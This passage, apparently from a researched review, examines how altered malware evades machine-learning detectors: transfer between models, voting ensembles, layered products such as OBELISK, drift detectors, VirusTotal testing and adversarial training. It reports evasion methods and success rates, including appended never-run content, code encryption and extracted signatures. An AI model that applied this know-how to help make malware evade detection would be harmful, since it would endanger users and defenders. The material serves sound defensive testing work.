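The selection probably favoured files that the forest already missed, since those needed no alteration to count as evading. The forest missed 40% of its 1,148 files before any attack, but only 23% of the 2,765 files in the MalConv test. The selection likely under-represents files that the forest caught easily, which would be the most informative for a transfer test.

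In the table, MalConv's "after" row for the samples made against the forest may be a mistaken copy of its "before" row. Both rows show 968 of 1,148 malware files caught and 32 false alarms on 212 harmless files. But the 606 files are part of the 1,148, and MalConv caught 459 of them before the attack and 541 after. For both results to be right, it must have caught exactly 82 fewer of the other 542 files after the attack. The harmless files would need a similar coincidence.

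The researchers filled ssdeep's database with the hashes of the test files themselves, so it recognised every original. It detected 97.1% of the samples made against MalConv because the altered files still resembled those originals. Its recall on malware missing from the database would be lower, possibly far lower.

### What happened to harmless files

Salman and colleagues ran the same attacks on harmless files to make the detectors flag them. MalConv's false positive rate rose from 8.2% to 81.8% on files altered to fool it, and the forest's rose from 46.2% to 94.3% on files altered to fool the forest. The attacks could therefore push verdicts in either direction, but users would not see these rates on ordinary software, which has not been altered this way.

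The attack on MalConv also transferred to the forest on harmless files, which the recall table does not show. On the 101 harmless files for which all three attacks finished, the forest raised 37 false alarms before alteration and 79 after the attack. If the forest had just been more likely to flag any altered code, it would have caught more of the altered malware too, but it caught less. The attack therefore increased both kinds of error, as intended, even though it never used the forest.

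ssdeep's FPR rose from 0% to 96.3% on files altered to fool it, although altering a harmless file should not make it resemble malware. The researchers' database held harmless files as well as malware, so they probably counted a harmless file as a false alarm when ssdeep no longer matched it to its original. A product that stores only malware hashes would not raise these false alarms.

On unaltered files, MalConv had an FPR of 8.2% and the forest 11.6%, compared with the 1% that EXE-Bench uses. A company could not run either detector with that many false positives. A stricter threshold would lower recall on unaltered malware, and altered malware would need a smaller drop in score to evade detection. At a usable FPR, the attacks may therefore reduce recall by more than the small losses in the recall table.

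The published counts do not give a transfer rate, meaning the share of samples evading MalConv that also evade another detector. Of the 2,765 samples made against MalConv, 1,708 evaded it and 724 evaded the forest. The counts don't show how many evaded both, so the transfer rate to the forest could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. For ssdeep, which missed 81 samples, it is at most 5%. Calculating the exact rates would require results for each file.

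### Letting the detectors vote

If samples rarely transfer, several different detectors together should catch what one of them misses. Salman and colleagues tested this on the 606 malware files and 101 harmless files that all three attacks had finished. They tried three rules for counting a file as malware: at least one detector flagged it, at least two did, or all three did. Each cell gives recall, then FPR.

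| Files | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% / 39.6% | 94.4% / 1.0% | 54.1% / 0% |
| Made against MalConv | 98.7% / 95.0% | 76.4% / 63.4% | 23.8% / 6.9% |
| Made against the forest | 99.8% / 96.0% | 94.7% / 20.8% | 53.3% / 2.0% |
| Made against ssdeep | 99.5% / 46.5% | 54.3% / 42.6% | 48.2% / 1.0% |

They recommend the majority rule, which needs two votes to flag a file. It worked well against samples made to evade the forest, but recall fell by 18 points on samples made against MalConv and by 40 points on those made against ssdeep. MalConv alone caught 76.2% of the ssdeep samples and the forest alone caught 66.3%, so the vote did worse than either.

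This happens because ssdeep detected every unaltered file, so the majority rule needed only one more vote. The attack on ssdeep removed its vote for most files, which then needed a detection from both MalConv and the forest. New malware with no match in ssdeep's database would also need both. If ssdeep flagged none of the 606 originals, the majority rule would catch only the 54.1% that both other detectors flag.

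Nobody attacked the vote itself in this experiment. Salman and colleagues argue that doing so would require changing the program more, and that heavily changed programs are easier to spot. To test this, they trained a tree model to separate altered files from originals. It recognised over 99% of the samples made against MalConv and the forest, and wrongly flagged at most 2.2% of originals. On the samples made against ssdeep, it recognised 71% and wrongly flagged 30% of originals.

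But the samples made against ssdeep were the most heavily changed, while most of the others differed from their originals by under 10%. The kind of change therefore mattered more than the amount. Salman and colleagues have better evidence within the ssdeep set, where another model recognised all 20 of the most changed files but only 11 of the 20 least changed. The sample is small, and a rule that flags altered code would also flag harmless programs whose makers rearrange code to protect it.

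They also submitted the common files to VirusTotal. The share of engines that flagged the malware dropped markedly after alteration, but few files were flagged by less than half of the engines. Whether a file that evades one model also evades the other layers of the same product is a separate question.

Other tests disagree about how well evasion transfers between detectors that read raw bytes and those that use EMBER features. *MAB-Malware* reports "quite high" transfer between MalConv and the EMBER tree model. That model used the full set of about 2,350 features, whereas Salman and colleagues' forest had no information from the headers. The experiments also used different attacks, so the difference in transfer may come as much from what the attacks changed as from the detectors.

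### Samples designed to transfer

Salman and colleagues used their samples as the attack produced them, whereas Hu and colleagues tried to make samples that would also evade other detectors. Hu's team used feature-space attacks on Android detectors, with data from the Drebin collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They represented each app by 10,000 binary features. The attack could only add features and could alter only a limited share of them.

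They supposed that a sample fails to transfer when its success rests on a few features that the surrogate happens to weigh heavily. Their method, BATE, therefore spreads the effect over many features. It measures this with an evenness score,

$$r = \frac{\lVert I\rVert_1}{n\,\lVert I\rVert_\infty}$$

where $I$ lists how much each of the $n$ features contributes to the surrogate's verdict. The score is the average contribution divided by the largest one. Four features that contribute 0.25 each give a score of 1, and contributions of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.29.

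The main test targeted a neural network with three hidden layers. The table compares BATE with a simpler attack that takes a single step along the gradient. A support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression are simple models that draw a boundary between the two classes.

| Surrogate | Attack | Limit 1% | Limit 3% | Limit 5% | Limit 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Single step | 4% | 73% | 91% | 91% |
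| SVM | BATE | 0% | 47% | 76% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | Single step | 5% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | BATE | 1% | 58% | 88% | 98% |
| Two-layer neural network | Single step | 27% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Two-layer neural network | BATE | 14% | 72% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary attack already transferred at over 90%, and BATE raised the highest transfer rate by only two to four points. BATE did worse than the single-step attack when the limit on changes was tight, because it needs a looser limit to spread its changes.

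Those rates apply to a case that is easy for the attacker, because the surrogate and the target were trained on the same files and used the same features. The attacker lacked only the target's design and weights. Hu and colleagues did not build working apps. Their tables also omit $N_s$, so a rate of 96% could describe most of the malware or a small part of it.

Transfer to other targets was also far lower. Hu and colleagues combined several models into one surrogate, a technique that often helps with images. At a limit of 6%, transfer from a combination of three simple models to the neural network reached 96%. Combinations that included a neural network reached 17% against the SVM, 24% against logistic regression and 12% against ridge regression, another simple model. Adding a copy of the target's own model type raised these rates to 19%, 40% and 30%, but lowered the rate against the neural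 network from 96% to 55%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low rates to overly complex surrogates, which agrees with the findings of Demontis and colleagues.

### Newer measurements

Alevcan and colleagues also found that a simpler attack transferred better. They trained a small neural network to imitate a random forest that classifies Windows files using 30 measurements based on EMBER. A single-step attack on the network made the forest misclassify up to 52.9% of the test files, against 45.2% for a ten-step attack. They attribute this to the longer attack adapting to quirks of the network.

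The result is hard to rely on. The forest misclassified 11.8% of the files before the attack, and the success rates count both those errors and errors on harmless files. Dividing the published figures gives a success rate on the surrogate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, although the paper describes it as rising with the budget. The attack also changed feature values without producing any files, and it trained the surrogate on the forest's verdicts, so the attacker needed to be able to query the forest.

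*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target on Android. The pairs combine seven kinds of model, three feature sets and two training periods. The surrogate and target were always trained on separate files. The test used only malware that every model caught before alteration, so clean recall was 100%.

The researchers tried each attack in two ways. In a plain transfer test, they made samples against the surrogate and submitted them to the target unchanged. In the other test, they used information from the surrogate to guide the attack, but could also submit up to 20 versions of each app to the target and see the verdicts.

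| How the surrogate differed from the target | Evasion by fixed samples | Evasion with up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training files only | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Training period | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Kind of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All of these | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Average over all pairs | 43.3% | 78.8% |

As the theory predicts, the fixed samples evaded detection more often when the models and features matched. But even when the detectors differed only in their training files, just six in ten samples evaded the second one, well below the 94% that Hu and colleagues found between two neural networks. Those two networks shared training data, which may partly explain the gap. The training period made no difference.

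The gap between the two columns shows how much a tester who uses only fixed samples can overstate recall under attack. On average, that tester would report 56.7%, while a few queries would lower it to 21.2%. McFadden and colleagues also found a gap for a detector trained by reinforcement learning. When the surrogate differed from the detector in every respect, fixed samples evaded it 4.2% of the time, and the attack with queries evaded it 41.1% of the time. These rates are based on the calculated effect of each code addition on the features, so they do not account for apps that would break.

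### What a failed transfer leaves open

A sample that transfers and still works as malware is direct evidence of a weakness in the detector, but one that fails to transfer shows only that the attack, using this surrogate model, did not expose one. Recall under a transfer attack is therefore an upper limit on the detector's recall against an attacker who can attack it directly. Defences that switch between models depend on samples failing to transfer, so testing them only with fixed samples can make them look stronger than they are.

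In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, too, a transferred change can raise the target's loss no more than the best direct change can. In practice, the direct attack may not find that change. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks made on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than direct ones when the attacker tampered with training data, and they note that others have seen the same with evasion. A surrogate with a smoother loss can lead the search to a better solution. In Salman and colleagues' test, the forest lost almost as much to samples made against MalConv as to samples made against itself, so a tester should not assume that the direct attack is stronger.

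Running both kinds of attack and counting a file as detected only if the detector catches it under both avoids that assumption. To interpret the transfer results, a reader also needs to know what the surrogate shared with the target (training files, features or design), how many samples evaded the surrogate, and whether the attack stopped at the surrogate's detection threshold or went further.

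## Does a weak model mean a weak security product?

When an altered file gets past a product's static model, the signatures or dynamic analysis may still stop it. Ponte and colleagues describe the three as levels that run from fastest to slowest. The signatures take hundredths of a second to check and form a blocklist, and a match ends the scan with a malicious verdict. An allowlist clears known harmless programs, which it recognises by their hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents). A file that matches neither list goes to the static model, and only the files the model doesn't settle go on to dynamic analysis.

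### Why testing one level can mislead

One alarm at any level blocks a file, unlike in the majority vote that Salman and colleagues tested. Suppose a tester runs 100 altered malware files through each level separately, and the signatures catch 30, the static model 40 and the dynamic model 50. If all three levels check every file, the product catches between 50 and 100 of them, depending on how much the catches overlap. The static model's 40% therefore understates the recall of the whole product.

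Testing each level separately can also overstate the product's recall. If the levels failed independently, 70% × 60% × 50% = 21% of the files would get through, which gives a recall of 79%. But the levels may miss the same files, and an attacker can concentrate on those, so recall may be only 50%. It can be even lower if the static model is allowed to clear files without sending them on, because the dynamic model might then never see the 50 files it would have caught. The product could then catch as few as 40.

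False alarms also add up. Three levels that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files can together flag up to 3%. A product that must stay at 1% needs stricter thresholds than its levels had when tested alone, so each level will catch less malware.

### OBELISK: four attackers against three levels

Vendors disclose too little about their products for outsiders to measure these effects, so Ponte and colleagues measured them on OBELISK. Its blocklist holds 236 public signatures that raised no false alarms on the training files, and its allowlist holds the hashes of 2,648 Windows system files. The static model has 1,000 boosted trees and uses the EMBER features. The dynamic model, Nebula, is a transformer that takes as input reports from an emulator, which imitates Windows to run the file and record what it does.

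The tests used the 700 malware files described earlier, altered only by adding content that never runs. The four attackers differ in what they know about the system. An attacker without OBELISK's static model optimises the files against a ready-made EMBER tree model. An attacker who has the signatures avoids adding content that matches them. No attacker knows OBELISK's thresholds or attacks its dynamic level. The last column gives the share of attacks that the signatures stopped in the standard configuration.

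| Attacker | Knows the signatures | Has the static model | Stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | about 75% |
| 2 | Yes | No | about 25% |
| 3 | No | Yes | about 75% |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | about 25% |

When attackers knew the signatures, about three-quarters of their attacks reached the static model, up from about a quarter. Having the static model made no noticeable difference to this share, as one would expect. Attacks also transferred to the whole system more often as the attackers' knowledge grew.

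The 75% is surprisingly high, because the signatures correctly settled only about 13% of the unaltered test files. Even if all of those were malware, the signatures caught no more than about 28% of the unaltered malware. Much of the 75% must therefore come from the alterations, which added content that happened to match a signature. *SLIFER*, an earlier study of a similar pipeline, also found that the attack left recognisable byte patterns, so signatures blocked more of the files with added content than dynamic analysis did. In some cases, however, the added content helped files evade signatures, because some signatures apply only to files within a certain size range.

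This makes the 75% figure fragile. The attacks took their added content from a few dozen sections of harmless programs, so one or two matching signatures could account for many of the detections. An attacker who happened to copy from other programs might do nearly as well as one who knew the signatures. Ponte and colleagues don't explain which level they credit when different levels stop different versions of the same file.

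The 25% may also be too high, because Ponte and colleagues collected the signatures in April 2025, three years after the test malware. Unlike with new malware, analysts had had time to write signatures for it. On the other hand, a commercial vendor has far more than 236 signatures.

Signatures are hard to keep secret in practice because products often store them on the customer's machine, and Ponte and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker could extract them. Some vendors also put the static model on that machine and run dynamic analysis in the cloud. An attacker who evades both the signatures and the static model may then have time to do damage before the cloud analysis returns a result.

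### What early filtering costs

In the standard configuration, the static model can flag a file but cannot clear one, so every harmless file that is not on the allowlist goes through the emulator. This takes at least four seconds per file on average, which Ponte and colleagues think is probably too slow for a working product. The other 36 configurations give the static model two thresholds, set by a number $\delta$. If $p$ is the model's estimate of the probability that a file is malware, the rule is:

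$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & p \le \delta \\ \text{send to dynamic analysis} & \delta < p < 1-\delta \\ \text{malicious} & p \ge 1-\delta \end{cases}$$

The researchers tried 12 values of $\delta$ from 0.0001 to about 0.037. A file with an estimate of 0.03 goes to the emulator when $\delta$ is 0.0001, but the static model clears it when $\delta$ is about 0.037.

They combined each value with three ways of training the levels. In some versions, they trained the later levels only on files that the earlier levels had not settled. This saves time because emulating a file takes about 8.1 seconds.

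| Configuration | Static model trained on | Dynamic model trained on | Can the static model clear a file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,212 files | 67,611 reports | No |
| Version 1 | 100,212 files | 67,611 reports | Yes |
| Version 2 | 79,319 files | 67,611 reports | Yes |
| Version 3 | 79,319 files | 3,373 to 59,461 reports | Yes |

The standard configuration had the highest worst-case recall against almost every attacker. Versions 1 and 2 came next, at intermediate values of $\delta$, and version 3 was the least robust. Ponte and colleagues show each configuration's recall only in charts, but they report that the most robust form of version 3 lost less than 10% on average compared with the standard configuration.

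Version 1 uses the same training data as the standard configuration and differs only in its filtering, so the filtering accounts for its lower robustness. If an attacker pushes the static model's estimate below $\delta$, the file evades the whole system, because the emulator never receives it. In the standard configuration, the dynamic model would still analyze the file.

A very small $\delta$ did not give the best result either. Versions 1 and 2 were most robust at about 0.003 and 0.005, probably because a tiny $\delta$ also raises the threshold for a malicious verdict. At 0.0001, the static model can flag a file only if its estimate is at least 0.9999, and it passes everything less certain to a less accurate dynamic model.

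Tests on unaltered files would not reveal the problem. Version 3 with the largest $\delta$ was the fastest to train and had a clean recall of about 96% at a false positive rate of about 1%. But under attack, many files got past it by evading the static model alone, and its dynamic model stopped almost none of the rest. A buyer who compared only clean recall and training speed might well choose it.

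Attacks also slowed the system down. The altered files were larger, and those that got past the first two levels had to be emulated. Those levels usually stop malware before emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could use this slowdown to overload the dynamic level.

### Why the dynamic level added little

In OBELISK, dynamic analysis rarely caught what the static model missed, and it contributed to the defence only when Ponte and colleagues had trained it on all the available reports. This is surprising because the added content never runs, so an altered file should behave much the same in the emulator as the original.

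The attacks did not target this level, so most of its failures are probably not evasions, and the model would probably have missed many of the same files unaltered. Ponte and colleagues describe dynamic models as generally less accurate than static ones. Harmless and malicious programs often do similar things, and reports contain a lot of noise. The emulator also failed on about 22% of the training files, which left the model with less to learn from. Ponte and colleagues call Nebula one of the best dynamic models available, so they attribute its limits to the state of the field.

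They expect their robustness figures to be optimistic because nobody attacked the program's behaviour. The existing tools for such attacks either have no public code, depend on a sandbox that its developers no longer maintain, or change only feature values. *Tarallo* does alter real programs, but it depends on an unmaintained sandbox. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) supports this expectation. It found that a commercial antivirus company's model, trained on reports from dynamic analysis, was vulnerable to adversarial malware. The model had learned to associate incidental details in the reports with harmless or malicious files, and an attacker could change those details.

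The figures are also optimistic because no attack was optimised against the whole system. Optimising one that way might require waiting for the emulator at every attempt. With 500 attempts per file at 8.1 seconds each, one file would take over an hour. Running a single attack on a single configuration over 700 files would take about 33 days if the attempts ran one after another.

OBELISK's recall under attack is therefore an upper limit only for OBELISK. Commercial products may have better signatures and richer behavioural data, so their recall could be higher. The way the levels affect one another is more likely to apply to those products than the figures are.

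### Adding a detector for unusual files

Some systems add a different check after the classifier. A drift detector measures how far a file departs from the training data, and the operator sends the most unusual files to a human analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested what this adds under attack. An altered file succeeds only if the classifier calls it harmless and it also stays out of the $k$ most unusual files, which the analyst inspects. Their overall success rate is

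$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x'_i) = \text{harmless and } s(x'_i) < s_{(k)}\right]$$

where $x'_i$ is an altered file, $f$ is the classifier, $s$ is the drift score (higher means more unusual) and $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest drift score among one month's ordinary files. In most experiments $k$ was 500, out of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps.

The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build a surrogate model. The attack computed one set of feature changes, which could only increase feature values, and applied it to all the malware. On Windows it could change just 17 of 2,381 features, because changing the others might break the file.

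Against the classifier alone, larger changes evaded detection more often. When the changes were computed on a surrogate of the same design as the classifier, evasion on the Windows data rose from 77.7% at the tightest limit on change size to 100% at the two loosest. On the Android data, it rose from 72.1% with 50 changed features to 98.9% with 500.

With a drift detector called CADE added, the overall success rate could fall as the changes grew. CADE uses a neural network to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers, trained so that files of the same class lie close together. Its score for each class compares a file's distance $d$ from the centre of the class with the median distance $\tilde d$ of the training files:

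$$a = \frac{|d - \tilde d|}{b\,\tilde d}$$

$b$ is a constant. With $b = 1$ and a median distance of 2, a file at distance 3 scores 0.5 and a file at distance 10 scores 4. The file's drift score is the lower of its scores for the two classes. Large changes produce combinations of features that were absent from the network's training data, so they can move a file across the classifier's boundary but leave it far from the centre of the harmless class. The analyst then inspects the file.

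Another drift detector, Transcendent, draws a boundary between the two classes and treats a file far from it as typical of its class. A large change can therefore make a file count as unusual in CADE but ordinary in Transcendent. The attacks did much better still when Transcendent took its measurements from inside a network with the classifier's design that had not been trained to keep the two classes far apart. So whether a second check helps depends on whether the attack on the first one changes what the second one measures.

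Yang and colleagues give the overall rates only in charts, and they changed feature values without producing working files. They also assume that the analyst always recognises malware. Their formula compares each altered file with the ordinary files as if it had arrived alone. If an attacker sent more than 500 very unusual files in a month, the analyst could not inspect them all, and the formula would count some of the missed files as caught.

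### What a test on VirusTotal can show

Researchers can't inspect the internals of commercial products as they can with OBELISK, so many submit their altered files to VirusTotal instead. Submitting each original and its altered version at about the same time shows how many engines stop flagging the file. This is useful evidence about whether attacks transfer to detectors whose design nobody outside the company knows, but weaker evidence about what would happen on a customer's computer.

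VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* advises against using the service to compare products. Its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis and firewall. It also mixes desktop engines with engines made for the edge of a company's network, where vendors can accept more false alarms. Some engines are set to be more or less aggressive than the customer's default. VirusTotal adds elsewhere that vendors often configure their engines for the service, with stronger heuristics (general rules for spotting suspicious features), cloud connections or signatures still under test.

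The error can therefore be in either direction. The engine is weaker than the product if it lacks the behavioural layer, but more likely to flag a file if its heuristics are stronger. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) similarly notes that a low count on VirusTotal doesn't mean a product would allow the malware to run.

In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016) collected 3,605 malware files in late 2013 and scanned them daily for a month with nine vendors' installed products and the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. The VirusTotal engine had the higher detection rate for seven of the nine vendors. Over all the scans, the rates were 98.7% on VirusTotal and 98.5% for the installed products, but individual vendors differed more. On the first scan of each file, one vendor's VirusTotal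 engine caught 98.1% and its installed product 94.6%, while another vendor's VirusTotal engine caught 98.3% and its installed product 99.9%. None of this malware had been altered for the test, and both the products and VirusTotal have changed since 2013, so the results show only that either version can detect more than the other.

*MalFox* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it can be to interpret a score from many engines. The system altered malware mainly by encrypting the malicious code so that it would unpack itself when run. The researchers submitted 1,000 test files to 82 engines on VirusTotal. The average share of engines that flagged a file fell from 68.8% to 29.7%, a drop of 39.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative drop of 56.8%.

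If every engine returned a verdict on every file, the 29.7% equals the average of the engines' separate recall figures:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} c_e(i)\right) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_e(i)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of files, $E$ the number of engines, and $c_e(i)$ is 1 if engine $e$ flags file $i$ and 0 otherwise. But most customers use one product, and the average doesn't tell them how theirs did. An average of about 29% could mean that 24 engines caught everything and the other 58 caught nothing, or that every engine caught a little under a third of the files.

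Whether the attack succeeded also depends on how the engines' results are combined. At least 15 engines (18.3%) flagged each altered file. When Zhong and colleagues selected their malware, they counted a file as malicious if any engine flagged it. By that rule, recall under attack would be 100%.

The 99.0% accuracy in the paper's summary is the rate at which the altered files fooled a neural network that was part of MalFox, not an antivirus engine. Zhong and colleagues argue that their changes preserve the malware's behaviour, but they report no test of whether the altered files still ran. When a change encrypts the malware's code, that code has to decrypt itself before it can do harm, which gives an installed product that monitors running programs another chance to catch it.

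An attack's success against a research model can also be a poor guide to its success against commercial engines. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) tested altered files on a selection of leading antivirus engines, again through VirusTotal. Two generators that had learned to evade an EMBER-type tree model evaded the commercial engines only 2.31% and 2.61% of the time. Random changes of the same kinds had done poorly against the tree model and MalConv, ranking last of the three attacks, but they evaded the commercial engines 11.65% of the time on average, with a range from 2.15% to 34.48%.

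One explanation is that the trained generators had adapted to the quirks of one model, while random changes sometimes broke a signature. The wide range suggests the engines relied on different evidence. The leading engines in Košťál and Jureček's tests also differed.

### Tests of installed products

Independent laboratories avoid some of VirusTotal's problems by testing the products directly. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, explains in *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?* that it runs each product in a separate environment with its own internet connection. It leaves consumer products at their default settings, except that it turns on detection of potentially unwanted applications.

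It is harder to establish whether such tests include adversarial samples. Ponte and colleagues, who cite the laboratory AV-TEST, write that public comparisons report detection rates and false alarms but not robustness. The test files aren't public, so outsiders can't check them for altered malware. Recent malware may well include files that criminals have altered to evade detection, but without the unaltered originals nobody can separate clean recall from recall under attack.

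A laboratory could distinguish a weak model from a weak product by testing each original file and its altered version on the same installed product, with the same settings and on the same day, and running any file the product doesn't block. It would also need to test harmless files, because AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) warns that lax signatures or heuristics make it easy to score high on malware while causing more false positives.

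## Do hardened detectors resist attacks they were not trained on?

Developers who find that altered malware evades their detector usually respond with adversarial training. They alter some of the training malware in the same way, keep the label "malware" and train the detector on it. In the standard form, an attack and a training step alternate. For each file, the attack searches for the altered version that the current model gets most wrong, and the training step then adjusts the model to classify that version correctly:

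$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training file with label $y$, $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions that the attack may make, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The maximum represents the attack and the minimum represents the training. Some developers instead alter the files once, add the altered versions to the training set, and train the model from scratch. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) calls this simpler method adversarial retraining.

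Either way, the detector learns only from alterations in $N(x)$, and only from those that the attack happens to find.

### Learning the attack or learning the malware

Suppose the training attack always adds a section of text copied from harmless programs. The detector could learn to rely on evidence the attack leaves in place, such as the functions the malware imports. It would then probably resist other attacks that leave those imports alone. But it could also learn to treat a section of copied text as a sign of malware. It would then catch nearly every sample from this attack and gain nothing against an attack that rewrites code.

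High recall on the attack used in training doesn't show that a detector can resist other attacks, because the detector may have only learned to recognize that one. Salman and colleagues showed that attacks leave traces a model can learn by training a tree model that spotted altered files.

To check whether a hardened detector recognizes malware or only the traces of its training attack, a tester can use an attack that changes something else, or apply the training attack to harmless files. A detector that has learned the traces will flag the altered harmless files too.

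Few evaluations have tested hardened detectors on attacks they were not trained on. *Phantomware* describes several whose training and test samples came from the same attacks. One of them tested EXE-scanner, a model trained only on altered malware and placed behind an existing detector. EXE-scanner raised the detection rate from 91% to over 97%, but how it would do against an attack missing from its training data is unknown.

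### Five pitfalls in testing hardened detectors

Bostani and colleagues trained deep networks, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees on Android apps, hardened them in many ways and attacked them again. They used two feature sets, the long, sparse one from Drebin and the shorter, denser RAMDA. They identified five pitfalls.

**Crediting the training with what the attack limit did.** Testers usually cap the number of features an attack may change, and the cap protects even an ordinary detector. To remove this effect, Bostani and colleagues calculate

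$$R_{AT} = R_h - (R_{v1} - R_{v2})$$

where $R_h$ is the hardened model's recall under the capped attack, $R_{v1}$ is the original model's recall under the same attack, and $R_{v2}$ is the original model's recall when the attack has no cap. If these are 70%, 40% and 5%, the cap accounts for 35 points and the training for the other 35%. A tester who reports 70% doubles the apparent benefit. The correction assumes that the cap protects both models equally, which may not be true. Running the uncapped attack on the hardened model would avoid the assumption.

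Bostani and colleagues hardened a deep network that uses Drebin features with the transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. After the correction above, the network's recall was 63.6% under that attack and 0.5% under EvadeDroid, in which the attacker knows nothing about the detector's internals. Testing with only the first attack would have made the defence look successful. Bostani and colleagues recommend testing with at least one attacker who has full knowledge of the detector and one who has none, since the two may exploit different weaknesses.

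Two training runs with the same settings gave different F1 scores, so a tester who runs each setting once may mistake a lucky run for an improvement. Results can also jump between neighbouring settings. A decision tree on RAMDA features had a corrected recall of 58.1% with a cap of 50 changes, 18.8% with a cap of 55 and 49.2% with a cap of 60. Bostani and colleagues advise making runs repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. A tester also needs to run several seeds to learn how much the result depends on chance.

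An SVM hardened with EvadeDroid had 41.8% recall under the transplantation attack when it used RAMDA features, but 0.5% when it used Drebin features. Someone who tested it only with RAMDA features might have concluded that the training method works in general.

High recall under an attack that cannot produce a working program may be a poor guide to recall on real malware, because no attacker could make those changes. Training on such attacks can also harm the detector. Training an SVM with a gradient attack on the feature values lowered its F1 on unaltered apps from 86.1% to 72.6%, while training with the transplantation attack lowered it only to 85.1%.

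Unrealistic attacks can still be useful for training. On Drebin features, a deep network trained with a simpler feature-space attack had 59.3% recall under the transplantation attack and 48.6% under EvadeDroid, with no loss of F1. Training on the transplantation attack gave far less balanced protection. The fifth pitfall therefore applies more to choosing an attack for testing than to choosing one for training.

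Bostani and colleagues also compared the features changed during training with those changed during the later attack. Recall tended to be higher where the two sets overlapped. A detector hardened against changes to one set of features would be expected to fail when an attack changes others, as the network did against EvadeDroid.

### A detector that adapts to drift

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, ran the cross-attack test on Windows malware. Their detector, AdvDA, converts each program to an image and classifies it with ResNet-18, a network pretrained on photographs. To keep up with drift, developers retrain it every month on older labelled files, here from March to May 2024, and 500 labelled files from the current month. The training pushes the network to represent old and new files similarly. Li and colleagues tested each monthly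 version on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024.

They attacked the detector in two ways. The feature-space attack is white-box and shifts the brightness of every pixel by at most 2 of 255 levels, or at most 8 in the stronger version. The file-level attack, MalGuise, is a query attack that reroutes calls inside a real program and may enlarge the file by up to 5%. They then hardened the detector against each attack and ran both attacks on every version.

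The table gives the share of files detected before the attack that evaded detection after it, averaged over five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. For training on small pixel changes, it shows the version with the lowest evasion rate under that attack.

| Altered samples used in training | Evasion, small pixel changes | Evasion, large pixel changes | Evasion, file-level attack | Clean recall |
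|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Altered files, recent malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered files, recent and older malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of training helped only against its own attack. Training on pixel changes did not reduce evasion by altered files by more than the month-to-month variation, and training on altered files left the detector defenceless against pixel changes. Protection also did not extend to a stronger version of the same attack. The model that held evasion to 3.2% under small pixel changes had 75.9% evasion under large ones. Training on the large changes cut that figure to 12.1% but lowered clean recall to 57.5%.

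The detector in the last row has the lowest evasion rate under the file-level attack but is almost useless. Multiplying clean recall by the share of attacked files still detected gives a rough recall under attack of 61% for the undefended model, 66% after training on altered recent malware and 30% after adding altered older malware. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using recent malware only. Adding the older malware also increased the preparation time for each monthly update from 0.76 to 18.4 hours, because the attack had to run on all of it.

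Li and colleagues suggest that file changes are specific to each program, so altered versions of older malware teach the detector little about newer malware. Their method may add to the loss because it replaced the older malware's original features with altered ones, which gave the model much less chance to learn what the unaltered files looked like.

These evasion rates cover only malware that all nine models in the study caught, which was between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false positive rate. Using the same files makes the comparison fair but leaves out most of the malware, because the weakest model caught only 31.3% of it on average. The models detected the shared files most confidently, and an attacker would probably find the excluded files easier to disguise.

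The undefended detector's 12.9% may understate its vulnerability, since the same attack evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time on malware from this study. Li and colleagues think that a network trained on photographs is insensitive to small, scattered changes. But the ResNet18 picture classifier in EXE-Bench failed even against small changes to the header, so another file-level attack might do much better against AdvDA too. The 100% under pixel changes may overstate the vulnerability, because Li and colleagues changed only the pictures and produced no working programs.

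One proposed defense runs two models, each hardened against a different attack, and flags a file if either model does. An attacker would have to evade both, but the two models' false alarms would add up, and nobody has tested the combination yet.

### Malicious software packages

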